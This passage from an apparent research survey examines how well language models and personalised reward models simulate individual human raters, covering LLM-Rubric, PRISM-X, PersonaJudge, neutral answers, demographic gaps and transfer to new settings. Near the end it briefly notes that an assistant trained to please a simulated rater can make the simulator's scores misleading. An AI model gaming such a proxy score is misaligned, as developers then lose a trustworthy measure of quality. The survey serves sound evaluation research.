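| Short reply | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.7 |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives Maria a 70% chance of choosing the long reply and Tom a 20% chance. The shared score alone would give both of them a 45% chance.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the features and each rater's weights from the choices of many raters, so nobody has to name the features. Their version has no separate r₀, which can count as one more feature. For a new person, they keep the features fixed and fit only that person's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns, so it needs far less data than training a whole model.

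### LLM-Rubric

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, use the same idea to predict the score that a particular rater would give a whole dialogue. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, reads the dialogue and answers nine multiple-choice questions separately. Eight are about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.
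2. The method records the probability of every possible answer, not just the likeliest one.
3. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and estimates how likely the rater is to give each answer.
4. The predicted score is the average answer. If the network gives the scores 1 to 4 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the prediction is 2.8.

Each layer of the network adds a shared set of weights, W, to a set for the particular rater, W_a:

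output = σ((W + W_a) × input)

The final layer has the same structure but converts its results into probabilities. The network could learn, for instance, that one rater forgives missing citations and another almost never gives a 4. GPT-3.5 doesn't change. Training first fits the network to the raters' answers to all nine questions, then concentrates on predicting satisfaction.

The training data came from 24 professional raters, who read 250 conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, between simulated users and five assistants. Three raters rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings remained after quality checks, or about 31 per rater. For the final test, 13 of these raters talked to three of the assistants themselves and rated the resulting 223 conversations.

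The table shows the results for satisfaction in these real conversations. The error is the root-mean-square error, in points on the four-point scale.

| | Error | Correlation with real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average training rating for everyone | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's own answer, uncalibrated | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same answer, calibrated for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric without rater-specific weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
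| Full LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The full method has less than half the error of the uncalibrated model, which is less accurate than guessing the same value every time. The rater-specific weights reduce the error by 30%, and removing them increases it more than removing either stage of training.

However, the errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, where guessing the same score every time again gives an error of 0.82, LLM-Rubric's correlation is 0.401. A predictor with that correlation can't have an error below about 0.75 (0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²)), but LLM-Rubric's reported error is 0.396. Both figures could be right if the team calculated correlations separately for each rater, although the paper says they were calculated across all raters and dialogues. The personal version does better on both measures, but it is unclear by how much.

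Much of the benefit may also come from learning how each rater uses the scale. In another test, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the rater's real answers to the other eight questions. The error was 0.389 without rater-specific weights and 0.289 with them. Keeping the shared weights and only rescaling the final score for each rater gave most of that improvement, with an error of 0.302.

Knowing that Tom is a harsh marker helps to predict his scores, but not which of two replies he will prefer, because harsh marking lowers both scores without changing their order. It could still help to predict when he will call two replies equal. This would fit PersonaJudge, where the gains came mainly from neutral answers.

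Hashemi and colleagues also added examples to GPT-3.5's prompt in a pilot experiment and found no significant improvement. They didn't compare their network with a stronger model shown the same rater's past judgments.

### Personal tuning in PRISM-X

PRISM-X tested whether people like the replies of an assistant trained on their own ratings. One assistant was tuned on pooled ratings with ordinary DPO. The other was tuned to individuals with P-DPO, which adds a learned vector for each person. This vector fills ten token positions before the prompt and acts like a description of the person, though it isn't written in words.

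Each person's vector is a mixture of K components that everyone shares:

e_u = w_u1 × V₁ + … + w_uK × V_K

Training adjusts the components V, the personal weights w_u and the language model's own weights together. It minimises

loss = −α × log σ(β × m_u) − (1 − α) × log σ(β × m₀)

Here m_u is the m from ordinary DPO (the preferred reply's gain over the rejected one), calculated with the person's own vector. m₀ is the same gain calculated with a generic vector, which is used for people who have given no ratings. α sets the balance between m_u and m₀.

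Before the conversations that they ranked and rated, participants chose the best of the four replies to their opening message. The table shows these choices and how each assistant's rating, from 0 to 100, differed from that of the ordinary, untuned one:

| | First choice in the opening turn | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
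| Ordinary | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounts for about two thirds of the individually tuned assistant's lead over the ordinary assistant in opening choices, and three quarters of its lead in ratings. The difference between the two tuned assistants was borderline significant in the opening turn (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction) and not significant for the top choice after the full conversations. In ratings, it was significant but small, at 1.5 points out of 100.

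This suggests that PRISM's participants share many preferences, even though they come from dozens of countries. One shared preference is for longer replies. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen, and the tuned assistants' first replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary assistant.

But a small gap doesn't prove that people have similar tastes. Each personal vector was based on a modest number of two-year-old ratings, although 92% of participants agreed that the wishes they wrote at that time still reflected their preferences. The pooled model may also have inferred some individual tastes from the topics people raised. A fifth option, an assistant with another participant's vector, would have shown how much matching the vector to the person mattered.

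The experiment is also only indirect evidence about predicting judgments, because participants rated what the assistants wrote. A model could predict Maria's choices well and still be too weak to write replies she likes. It could also write replies she likes without having learned her particular preferences, if most people like those replies. P-DPO implies a score for any reply, which is β times the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability of writing it to the original model's. Testing whether this score predicts people's held-out ratings would address the question directly.

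The prompted assistant did worst even though its personal information took up at least 17 times as many tokens as the learned vectors. This result favours training, but the prompts contained descriptions of people instead of examples of their choices. Kirk and colleagues add that they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, so prompting probably works better with the strongest models.

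### Pooled, personal and prompted models on the same ratings

Cai and colleagues compared prediction methods on 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six dialogues each, and on 40 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. The main training included half of the people. The other half were called "unseen", although the models were later adapted to them using some of their ratings.

Meta Reward Modeling gives each person two weights. To simulate adapting to a new person, training adjusts these weights by one step using a few of someone's ratings, then checks the predictions against that person's other ratings. Finally, it updates the shared starting weights and features so that a single step gives better predictions.

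These are the accuracies in percent for unseen people, with 100 ratings from each person in the main Reddit training and 50 from each unseen person:

| | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no training on these ratings | 60.1 | 64.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 65.2 | 69.6 |

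Pooled training adds about four points to the general model's accuracy on PRISM, and the best personal method adds one more. Several other personal methods did no better than the pooled model. Personal weights can also reduce accuracy, which fell to 63.1% on PRISM when the team fitted each person's weights independently, without the rehearsal.

The comparison between training and prompting is imperfect because the methods start from different models. The pooled and personal models build on a reward model that had already learned from many human preferences, while SynthesizeMe builds on an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Fine-tuning improved SynthesizeMe by about one point on PRISM and two on Reddit, but it used many people's ratings, so the gain doesn't show how much training on one person's ratings would help. The Llama model is also small and dates from 2024, and a much stronger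 model might learn more from the same examples.

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a newer method, which they tested on 38 frequent Chatbot Arena users. Nineteen of them had 25 ratings each for the main training. The other 19 were left out of that training and had 12 ratings each. The method predicted 83.0% of the first group's choices correctly and 81.0% of the second's, compared with 80.3% and 78.1% for a pooled model. There were only 571 test comparisons in all, so a three-point lead is about 17 more correct predictions.

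PerSPL's main innovation is to use replies that nobody has rated. This is difficult because comparisons fix only the difference between two scores. Suppose a model scores the liked and disliked replies to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the disliked reply to the first prompt scores far above the liked reply to the second. PerSPL therefore pushes the average score of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. It then estimates how likely each person is to choose a reply with a given score, and trains on its most confident predictions.

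On the Reddit data, these guesses raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.7% for people in the main training and from 69.7% to 70.1% for unseen people. Without the centring step, the guesses lowered accuracy.

A personal model's lead also depends on how good the pooled model is. With 100 ratings per person on Reddit, PerSPL beat Xu and colleagues' pooled model by 7.5 points among people included in the main training. But that pooled model scored 63.2%, less than the general reward model it started from. Cai and colleagues' pooled model reached 67.8% in a very similar test, which would reduce the lead to about three points.

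Benchmarks that include larger models don't settle the question either. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write one reply that met a user's stated criteria and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate at telling the replies apart, even without seeing any information about the user. It scored 72–76% depending on the topic, while fine-tuned personal models with 8 billion parameters reached 68% at most. This may be partly because the replies that avoided the criteria were somewhat less helpful in general. Human raters gave them about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 for the others. The benchmark also has only one question per user, which gives the personal models little to learn from.

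*P-GenRM* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its trained model, also with 8 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation of 0.638 on a personalised question-answering dataset, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a general model almost 30 times as large. But every correlation in the comparison is a possible value for rankings of six items. If the correlations do come from six-item rankings, swapping two adjacent items in one of three rankings could produce the difference.

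No study seems to have cleanly compared the two methods on AI replies yet. A clean comparison would use the same raters, past judgments and strong model, and vary only whether the judgments are put in the prompt or used to train the weights. Chen and colleagues' study of sentence pairs could be a template, since it tests examples, written profiles and fine-tuning for the same four people. PersonaJudge's 40 judgments per rater would be enough to try methods that train only a few weights per rater, though these methods would need a way to predict neutral judgments. One option is to predict neutral when the two replies' scores differ by less than a threshold set for each rater.

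### When raters have opposite tastes

Training has a much larger advantage when the raters are artificial. Wang and colleagues compared models that read past choices in the prompt with a method that writes the same choices into the weights. For each past pair, it changes several of the model's weight matrices in a single step, without the usual training loop. In a simplified model with only one such matrix, the effect is to give every new reply a bonus:

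bonus = c × k · Σ(k⁺ − k⁻)

Here k is the list of numbers that represents the new reply inside the model, k⁺ and k⁻ represent the chosen and rejected replies in a past pair, and c is a positive constant. The sum runs over the person's past pairs. A reply scores higher when it resembles the replies the person chose more than the ones they rejected. The formula has the same form as w_u · φ(x, y), but the method gets w_u by adding up the differences k⁺ − k⁻ instead of fitting it.

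Swapping the labels of all past pairs would reverse this bonus exactly. In the test described earlier, where most predictions of the prompted models survived such a swap, this method changed 78% of its originally correct predictions. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, accuracies in percent were:

| Simulated raters | Pooled model | Choices in the prompt | Choices in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
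| UF-P-2 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 74.5 |
| UF-P-4 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| PersonalLLM | 50.0 | 56.0 | 62.5 |

The pooled model is at chance on two of these datasets, so the simulated tastes must largely cancel out. Real tastes overlap much more, since pooled models reach 64% on PRISM. Any personal method therefore has less to add with real people.

Barreto and colleagues found a similar contrast with larger prompted models. They created raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as the length of a reply or its number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a new rater, their trained model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten choices in the prompt, did no better than chance.

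The test favored the trained model because the raters' preferences followed the same kind of formula that the model fits. A rater who dislikes adverbs regardless of what a reply says is also unusual, and a language model's general sense of quality doesn't help predict such tastes.

### How many ratings are enough?

Learning which features people care about takes many raters. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on new people. With many raters, it is roughly

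√(2g × (W / n + B) / m)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of ratings from each. W is how much the model's error varies within a rater, B is how much it varies between raters, and g depends on how certain the limit has to be. Adding ratings per person reduces only the W term, while adding people reduces every term. If W and B are equal, 10,000 people with one rating each give a limit about seven times lower than 100 people with 100 ratings each.

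One rating may still be too few to learn a person's taste. Barreto and colleagues found that 30 choices were enough to fit a new simulated rater's own weights, and more helped only slightly. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of choices from 10 to 50 for unseen simulated users, accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. For real people's judgments of Reddit summaries, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 70.9% when the main training used 150 ratings per person instead of 100.

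The early plateau is partly due to how little these models can store about a person. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL gives each user two weights that must add up to 1, so it represents each user with a single number. A dozen ratings may be enough to estimate that number, and even with hundreds more, one number can't represent a complicated taste. Using more numbers per person could in principle, but Eldagla and colleagues fitted 4,096 per person and found no benefit, even for people with at least 250 comparisons.

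If a trained model has no ratings from a person, it can rely only on what raters have in common and whatever it can infer from the person's profile. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested this with models fine-tuned to predict individual people's ratings of texts. For people who weren't in the training data, adding demographic traits barely improved predictions over using the text alone. A developer who has no ratings from a person would probably do just as well with a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

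## Whose judgments are hardest to simulate?

PersonaJudge's simulators did worst on raters who often answered neutral or often disagreed with the others. Averaged over all 64 settings, accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 0.375 for the hardest rater to 0.565 for the easiest. On helpfulness, it ranged from 0.386 to 0.655. The accuracies for the hardest raters are barely better than random guessing.

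Some of the spread in scores is due to chance. Even if all raters were equally predictable, testing each on only 60 judgments could give their scores a standard deviation of up to about 0.065. The actual standard deviation was 0.050 on harmlessness and 0.082 on helpfulness. The harmlessness raters may therefore differ less than the range of their scores suggests, which would make it harder to find out why some are harder to simulate.

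### Why neutral raters get low scores

He and colleagues found that the simulator tended to be less accurate on helpfulness for raters who gave a larger share of neutral answers, and the correlation was strong (r = −0.894). The correlation for harmlessness was only −0.269, which could easily be chance with 21 raters.

Part of this effect is arithmetic. If a rater answers neutral on a share n of pairs, then

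accuracy = n × (recall for neutral) + (1 − n) × (recall for preferences)

On harmlessness, people answered neutral 43.9% of the time, but base judges did so only about 1–2% of the time. A base judge therefore misses nearly all of a rater's neutral answers, and its accuracy can hardly exceed the share of the rater's answers that are not neutral. For a rater who answers neutral 80% of the time, that limit is about 0.2, however well the judge predicts the rater's other answers.

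The simulated raters answered neutral more often than base judges, but still only 10–20% of the time by the paper's table of label shares. Their recall for neutral was 0.356 on harmlessness and 0.242 on helpfulness, compared with about 0.58 and 0.63 for preferences. If those figures were the same for every rater, accuracy would depend on n like this:

| Rater answers neutral | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
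|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 40% of the time | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Differences in how often raters chose neutral could therefore alone produce most of the range on helpfulness. The drop is also steeper on helpfulness, which fits the stronger correlation. The two helpfulness raters whose simulators never answer neutral probably strengthen the correlation further, because these raters rarely chose neutral themselves and scored 0.605 and 0.655.

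A rater can score low here and still be predictable. Someone who answers neutral 80% of the time is hard for these simulators to predict, but the own-majority baseline would be right 80% of the time.

### Who gained and who lost

The per-rater results show that the average gain on harmlessness came from a few people. These are the average scores across the four models for some of them:

| Harmlessness rater | Base judge | Simulated rater | Change |
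|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.121 | 0.531 | +0.410 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.445 | +0.232 |
| 19 | 0.346 | 0.530 | +0.184 |
| 28 | 0.508 | 0.436 | −0.072 |
| 24 | 0.625 | 0.516 | −0.109 |

The average gain of 2.8 points came entirely from raters 17, 4 and 19. For the other 18 raters, average accuracy fell from 0.490 to 0.476, and the simulators did worse than the base judges for 11 of the 21 raters. When the demonstrations included spoken reasons, the other 18 raters did gain, but only by about 1.6 points. The gain on helpfulness also came entirely from three raters (4, 10 and 17), while the average for the rest fell.

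Rater 17's very low base score suggests that they answered neutral on roughly 80% of pairs. The simulators must have predicted many of those answers correctly to reach 0.531, which helps explain why accuracy on harmlessness was only weakly related to how often raters answered neutral. Always answering neutral would probably have scored far higher.

The losses may have the opposite cause. Rater 24's high base score suggests that this rater seldom answers neutral, so a simulator that has learned to answer neutral would predict ties where the rater has a preference. Rater 28's base score was about average, so the explanation is less clear for that rater.

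### Did the simulators only learn to answer neutral?

With another rater's demonstrations, the simulators were about as accurate as the base judge on harmlessness and 2.5 points less accurate on helpfulness. If they had learned only that neutral is a common answer, these demonstrations should have helped almost as much as the target rater's own. The comparison is approximate because this control covers only 84% of the judgments, but it suggests that answering neutral more often doesn't help unless the simulator does so for the right people or the right pairs.

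The simulators may have learned how large a difference each rater needs before stating a preference. The balanced prompt doesn't show how rarely someone like rater 17 states one, but it does show what the pairs look like when they do. Knowing a rater's threshold is knowing something real about them, but not whether they like warmth or long lists.

This would also explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no advantage for a person's own weights in two-way choices, where such a threshold can't matter. Using the same method, they did find an advantage of about 33 points for artificial users with strong tastes.

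Researchers could use PersonaJudge's existing predictions to repeat the control separately for the two questions the simulator answers, whether the rater has a preference and which reply they prefer. If the rater's own demonstrations helped only with the first, the simulators would be learning how readily the rater states a preference rather than what kinds of replies they like.

### Raters who disagree with the others

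The other predictor of difficulty is how often a rater disagrees with the majority of the other raters. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.676 on helpfulness and −0.463 on harmlessness. How often raters chose neutral doesn't fully explain this. After adjusting for it, the correlation was −0.427 on helpfulness (p = 0.06) and −0.576 on harmlessness (p < 0.01).

A rater can disagree with the majority because of unusual tastes or because of inconsistency. A better simulator could learn unusual tastes but not inconsistency, and we can't tell the two apart without having the rater judge the same responses again. A language model's general sense of quality also tends to match common opinion, so even a base judge might do worse on dissenters.

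Some dissenters may have understood the task differently. In the *DICES-350* safety dataset, 123 people rated the same 350 conversations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some of them rated the whole conversation when they should have rated only the chatbot's last reply. Others marked a reply unsafe because it changed the subject without refusing the user's request. Both habits are consistent enough for a simulator to learn, but a developer would probably rather correct the first by rewriting the instructions.

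### What a neutral answer can mean

A rater may give a neutral answer because two replies are equally good, because both are bad, because the rater is unsure, or because the rater wants to finish quickly. A simulator would need different information to predict each of these. A real tie depends on the difference between the replies, whereas "both bad" depends on how good each reply is on its own. Doubt may depend on what the rater knows about the subject, and a rushed answer may have little to do with the text. A simulator that predicts neutral whenever two scores are close would mainly identify real ties.

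The recordings collected by He and colleagues might make it possible to separate these meanings of "neutral". Their raters gave about 920 neutral answers on harmlessness and 650 on helpfulness, and explained them aloud. Sorting the explanations would show which kinds of neutral answers the simulators miss.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets of votes from chatbot comparison sites, in which people called a draw in 30–40% of votes. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 user queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models probably gave the same correct answer. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made little difference.

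*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to contradict this last result. It found that pairs of models on Chatbot Arena tied more often when the votes for the two were nearly even, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. Both findings could be right, since an effect that is clear after averaging hundreds of votes may hardly help predict a single vote.

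Models' own use of ties depends heavily on the model and the question:

- In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even though ties included cases where both replies were poor.
- In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge tied 59.8% of pairs when it scored each reply separately but only 3.9% when it compared them directly.
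- In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called 14–18% of comparisons ties, while one small model with step-by-step reasoning called up to 92% ties. Larger models used ties less.

A simulator's raw rate of neutral answers therefore isn't a good estimate of the rater's. The rate needs to be calibrated against that rater's labels, and changing the model or the prompt could undo the calibration.

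Researchers have made some progress in detecting pairs without a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label and had them predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. This raised the models' AUROC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, this method detects disagreement between people rather than one person's doubt, and it can't tell "both good" from "both bad" for a particular rater.

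### Are some demographic groups simulated less well?

PersonaJudge has too few raters to compare demographic groups, so the evidence comes from other rating tasks. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. For each text, they compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings given by people from each group:

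similarity = 1 − (probability moved × steps moved) / 4

This measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

When given no profile of the rater, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. On average, their ratings were more similar to those of White raters than to those of Black raters, with a gap of 0.047 for instruction-tuned models (those with extra training to follow instructions) and 0.089 for models without that training. A gap of 0.047 is like getting another 19% of the ratings wrong by one step. There was almost no gap between men and women.

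Adding demographic profiles hardly changed the instruction-tuned models' average similarity to human raters, but similarity rose for some groups and fell for others. When Occhipinti and colleagues told these models to answer as a Black rater, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The models seem to have exaggerated a real difference. Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. The profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039, although women's own ratings were almost the same as the average.

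Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for one text might rest on one or two people. When the researchers checked for this, the ranking of groups held up for the instruction-tuned models. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Within this range, though, larger models were better at matching people in general but no better at using the profiles.

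Other studies differ on how common such gaps are. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that, in content moderation, models usually agreed least with men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30–50 from Oceania, although the pattern varied by model on one of its datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found, with a few exceptions, no gap between dominant and minority groups in how well a model predicted their ratings.

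Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Averages of so few answers are fairly inaccurate. If half of all women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers will typically be off by 25 percentage points. An accurate estimate of a group's average also may not help predict any individual's answer. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on rare or narrowly defined groups.

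### How an average hides a minority

A simulator can be much less accurate for a small group than its overall accuracy suggests. If a group makes up 10% of raters, and a simulator predicts their judgments correctly 30% of the time and everyone else's 60% of the time, its overall accuracy is still 57%. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test for replacing human raters separately within each group, because a model can pass the test on pooled data without matching a smaller group.

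The minority may also be people with rare tastes, whatever their demographics. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, compared reward models on artificial users, about 15% of whom had uncommon preferences, judging by the reported averages. These are the accuracies in percent on one of their two benchmarks:

| | All users | Common preferences | Rare preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
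| GPO, a personal method | 80.6 | 88.8 | 34.0 |
| P-RLHF, the approach behind PRISM-X's personal tuning | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.3 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 91.1 | 75.0 |

GPO did worse than chance for users with rare preferences, although its overall score looks respectable. Zhao and colleagues think this happens, even when the model can represent each user, because common preferences dominate the training data. Their method first trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one shared model to reproduce the right specialist's score differences, so it needs group labels only during training.

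The gaps may be smaller among real users. *P-GenRM* sorts PRISM participants into clusters with similar preferences, some much larger than others. It reports an accuracy of 65.2% when every cluster counts equally and 65.3% when every judgment does, so its model was about as accurate for small clusters as for large ones. But the method creates these clusters, and a person whose tastes fit none of them could still get poor predictions.

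## Does a simulated rater still work in a new setting?

It depends on what changes. Simulated raters can partly handle new items of a familiar kind, but the evidence on new topics and new wording is mostly discouraging. Training an assistant to please a simulator can also make the simulator's scores misleading. Suppose a developer has built a simulator of Maria from 40 of her judgments about which of two replies was more helpful. Several things could then change:

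| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | Maria judges new dialogues from the same dataset |
| Criterion | She judges which reply is more harmful |
| Wording | A few words in a reply change its meaning |
| Date | Two years pass |
| Person | The developer wants to predict Tom |
| Assistant | The replies come from an agent that changes flight bookings |
| Optimisation | An assistant has learned to score well with simulated Maria |

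PersonaJudge (He et al.) tested only on new items, with the dataset and criterion unchanged from the demonstrations. Other studies tested on new people, and trained models lost little accuracy on them once given some of each person's ratings.

### From one criterion to another

Ten PersonaJudge raters judged both harmlessness and helpfulness. If some people were easier to simulate than others, the simulator's accuracy for each rater on one task should correlate with its accuracy for that rater on the other. The correlation was 0.181, but with ten people the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the result rules out very little. Much of the difference in accuracy between raters is also due to chance, especially on harmlessness, which would make a real correlation harder to detect.

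The raters' use of neutral was more consistent. People who often answered neutral on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.728 (interval roughly 0.2 to 0.9). A developer could therefore use Maria's helpfulness judgments to guess whether she will answer neutral more or less often than other people when judging harmlessness.

We can't tell from either correlation whether demonstrations from one task help to predict judgments on the other, because the simulators always received demonstrations from the task they were predicting. Researchers could test this with the existing data by giving each of the ten simulators the rater's demonstrations from the other task and comparing the results with those from a stranger's demonstrations.

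### New topics and new circumstances

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict what a person believes and how that person's views would change. Their 54 participants gave opinions on healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules, and explained their reasons to a chatbot. They also said how they would feel if circumstances changed, for example if cameras kept footage for only two days.

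The models had two tasks. One was to infer a current belief, such as whether the person thought more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The other was to predict the person's answers after a change in circumstances, where a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. These are the accuracies in percent:

| | Current belief | After a change |
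|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with demographics | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| Best model or system | 77.6 | 68.6 |
| The person's own repeat answers | 84.8 | 85.7 |

Answers on another topic were practically useless for inferring current beliefs. They improved predictions of changes only about a fifth as much as answers on the same topic did.

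Li and colleagues conclude that the models match statements within a topic and don't form a consistent picture of the person. They may be right, but a person's views on one topic may also be of little use for predicting their views on another. For example, knowing what someone thinks of surveillance cameras might barely help to predict what they think of apartment buildings. Asking human judges to make the same predictions from the same answers would help to separate the two explanations.

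A method that retrieved relevant past answers did best on current beliefs, covering about 62% of the gap between the score from always guessing the most common answer and people's agreement with themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on changes in belief, covering about 38% of the equivalent gap. The figure for people's agreement with themselves is rough, because it comes from only 13 people who repeated the tasks 14 days later.

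Models often failed to predict that a new circumstance would change someone's mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a view would change in only 49% of cases, but when it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. A simulator of Maria might keep predicting that she wants long replies after she starts reading them on her phone.

The newest model in the study was GPT-5.1, from late 2025. It scored four points higher than GPT-4o on changes and about one point lower on current beliefs. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

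These results concern opinions about policy. Ratings of AI dialogue might transfer more easily, since a preference for short replies, for example, could apply to many topics. But Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found much lower accuracy on dialogues unlike a person's earlier ones, which suggests that topic matters for these ratings too.

### When a few words change the meaning

Small edits can reveal whether a model responds to what a text means or mainly to its resemblance to familiar text. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, edited 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed but most of the words didn't. They then had 374 people rate either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Two of the edits show the pattern:

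| Scenario | People: original | People: edited | GPT-4o mini: original | GPT-4o mini: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |

Across the scenarios, the edits moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o mini's by 0.42, and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, so the extra training made little difference.

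The correlation between human and model ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the edited ones. But a high correlation was very easy to reach on the original scenarios. Each had an average human rating below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a rule that only separated good acts from bad ones would have reached about 0.99. Many edited scenarios fell near the middle of the scale, where the order is harder to predict. The fall in correlation therefore reflects both the models' failure to adjust their ratings for the edits and a harder test, so comparing how far ratings moved is more informative.

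The models are also old. A leading model of late 2026 could probably distinguish shaming someone from shaving them, but its ratings still might not move as far as people's did.

This study doesn't concern dialogue ratings either. A comparable test for a simulated rater would change one important detail in a reply, such as the dose of a medicine, and check whether the simulated rater's judgment changes when the human rater's does.

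### Two years later

PRISM-X covers a much longer period than most retests. Between late 2023 and September 2025, the share of its 530 participants who used AI language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed participants their 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences.

The statements were somewhat less stable than this suggests. When participants could edit them, 46.8% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they averaged about 121 characters, roughly the length of a sentence, and the original statements were only two to five sentences long. Showing people an old statement and asking whether it still holds may also encourage them to agree.

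People can describe their preferences the same way years apart and still choose differently. Maria may have wanted "accurate and friendly" answers in both 2023 and 2025. If one of two replies in 2023 contained an obvious mistake, she chose by accuracy. If both replies are accurate in 2025, she chooses by friendliness, and her old judgments may reveal little about how friendly she likes a reply to be. Her standards can also change. A reply that seemed detailed to her in 2023 might seem thin once she uses AI every day.

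PRISM-X didn't ask people to judge the replies from 2023 again, so we don't know how many of their choices would have changed. There is some indirect evidence that the old ratings remained useful, since assistants tuned on them still beat the ordinary assistant in 2025. The advantage also held for conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the original study hadn't included. But most of the advantage came from pooled ratings, so it mainly suggests that shared preferences lasted. A better test of individual preferences would ask each person to rate a mix of new replies and ones they had judged in 2023.

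### A different kind of assistant

Simulators may also do worse when the assistant has to complete a task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers who wanted help with a flight or a shop order from an assistant that could look up and change records. Afterwards, people rated the assistant on several qualities, including its efficiency, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. The researchers also ran the same 165 tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

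Models gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated the assistant's overall quality by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness by 55%. If an error like this were the same for every assistant, researchers could correct it with a few human ratings. It would be harder to correct if the model overrated bad service more than good service.

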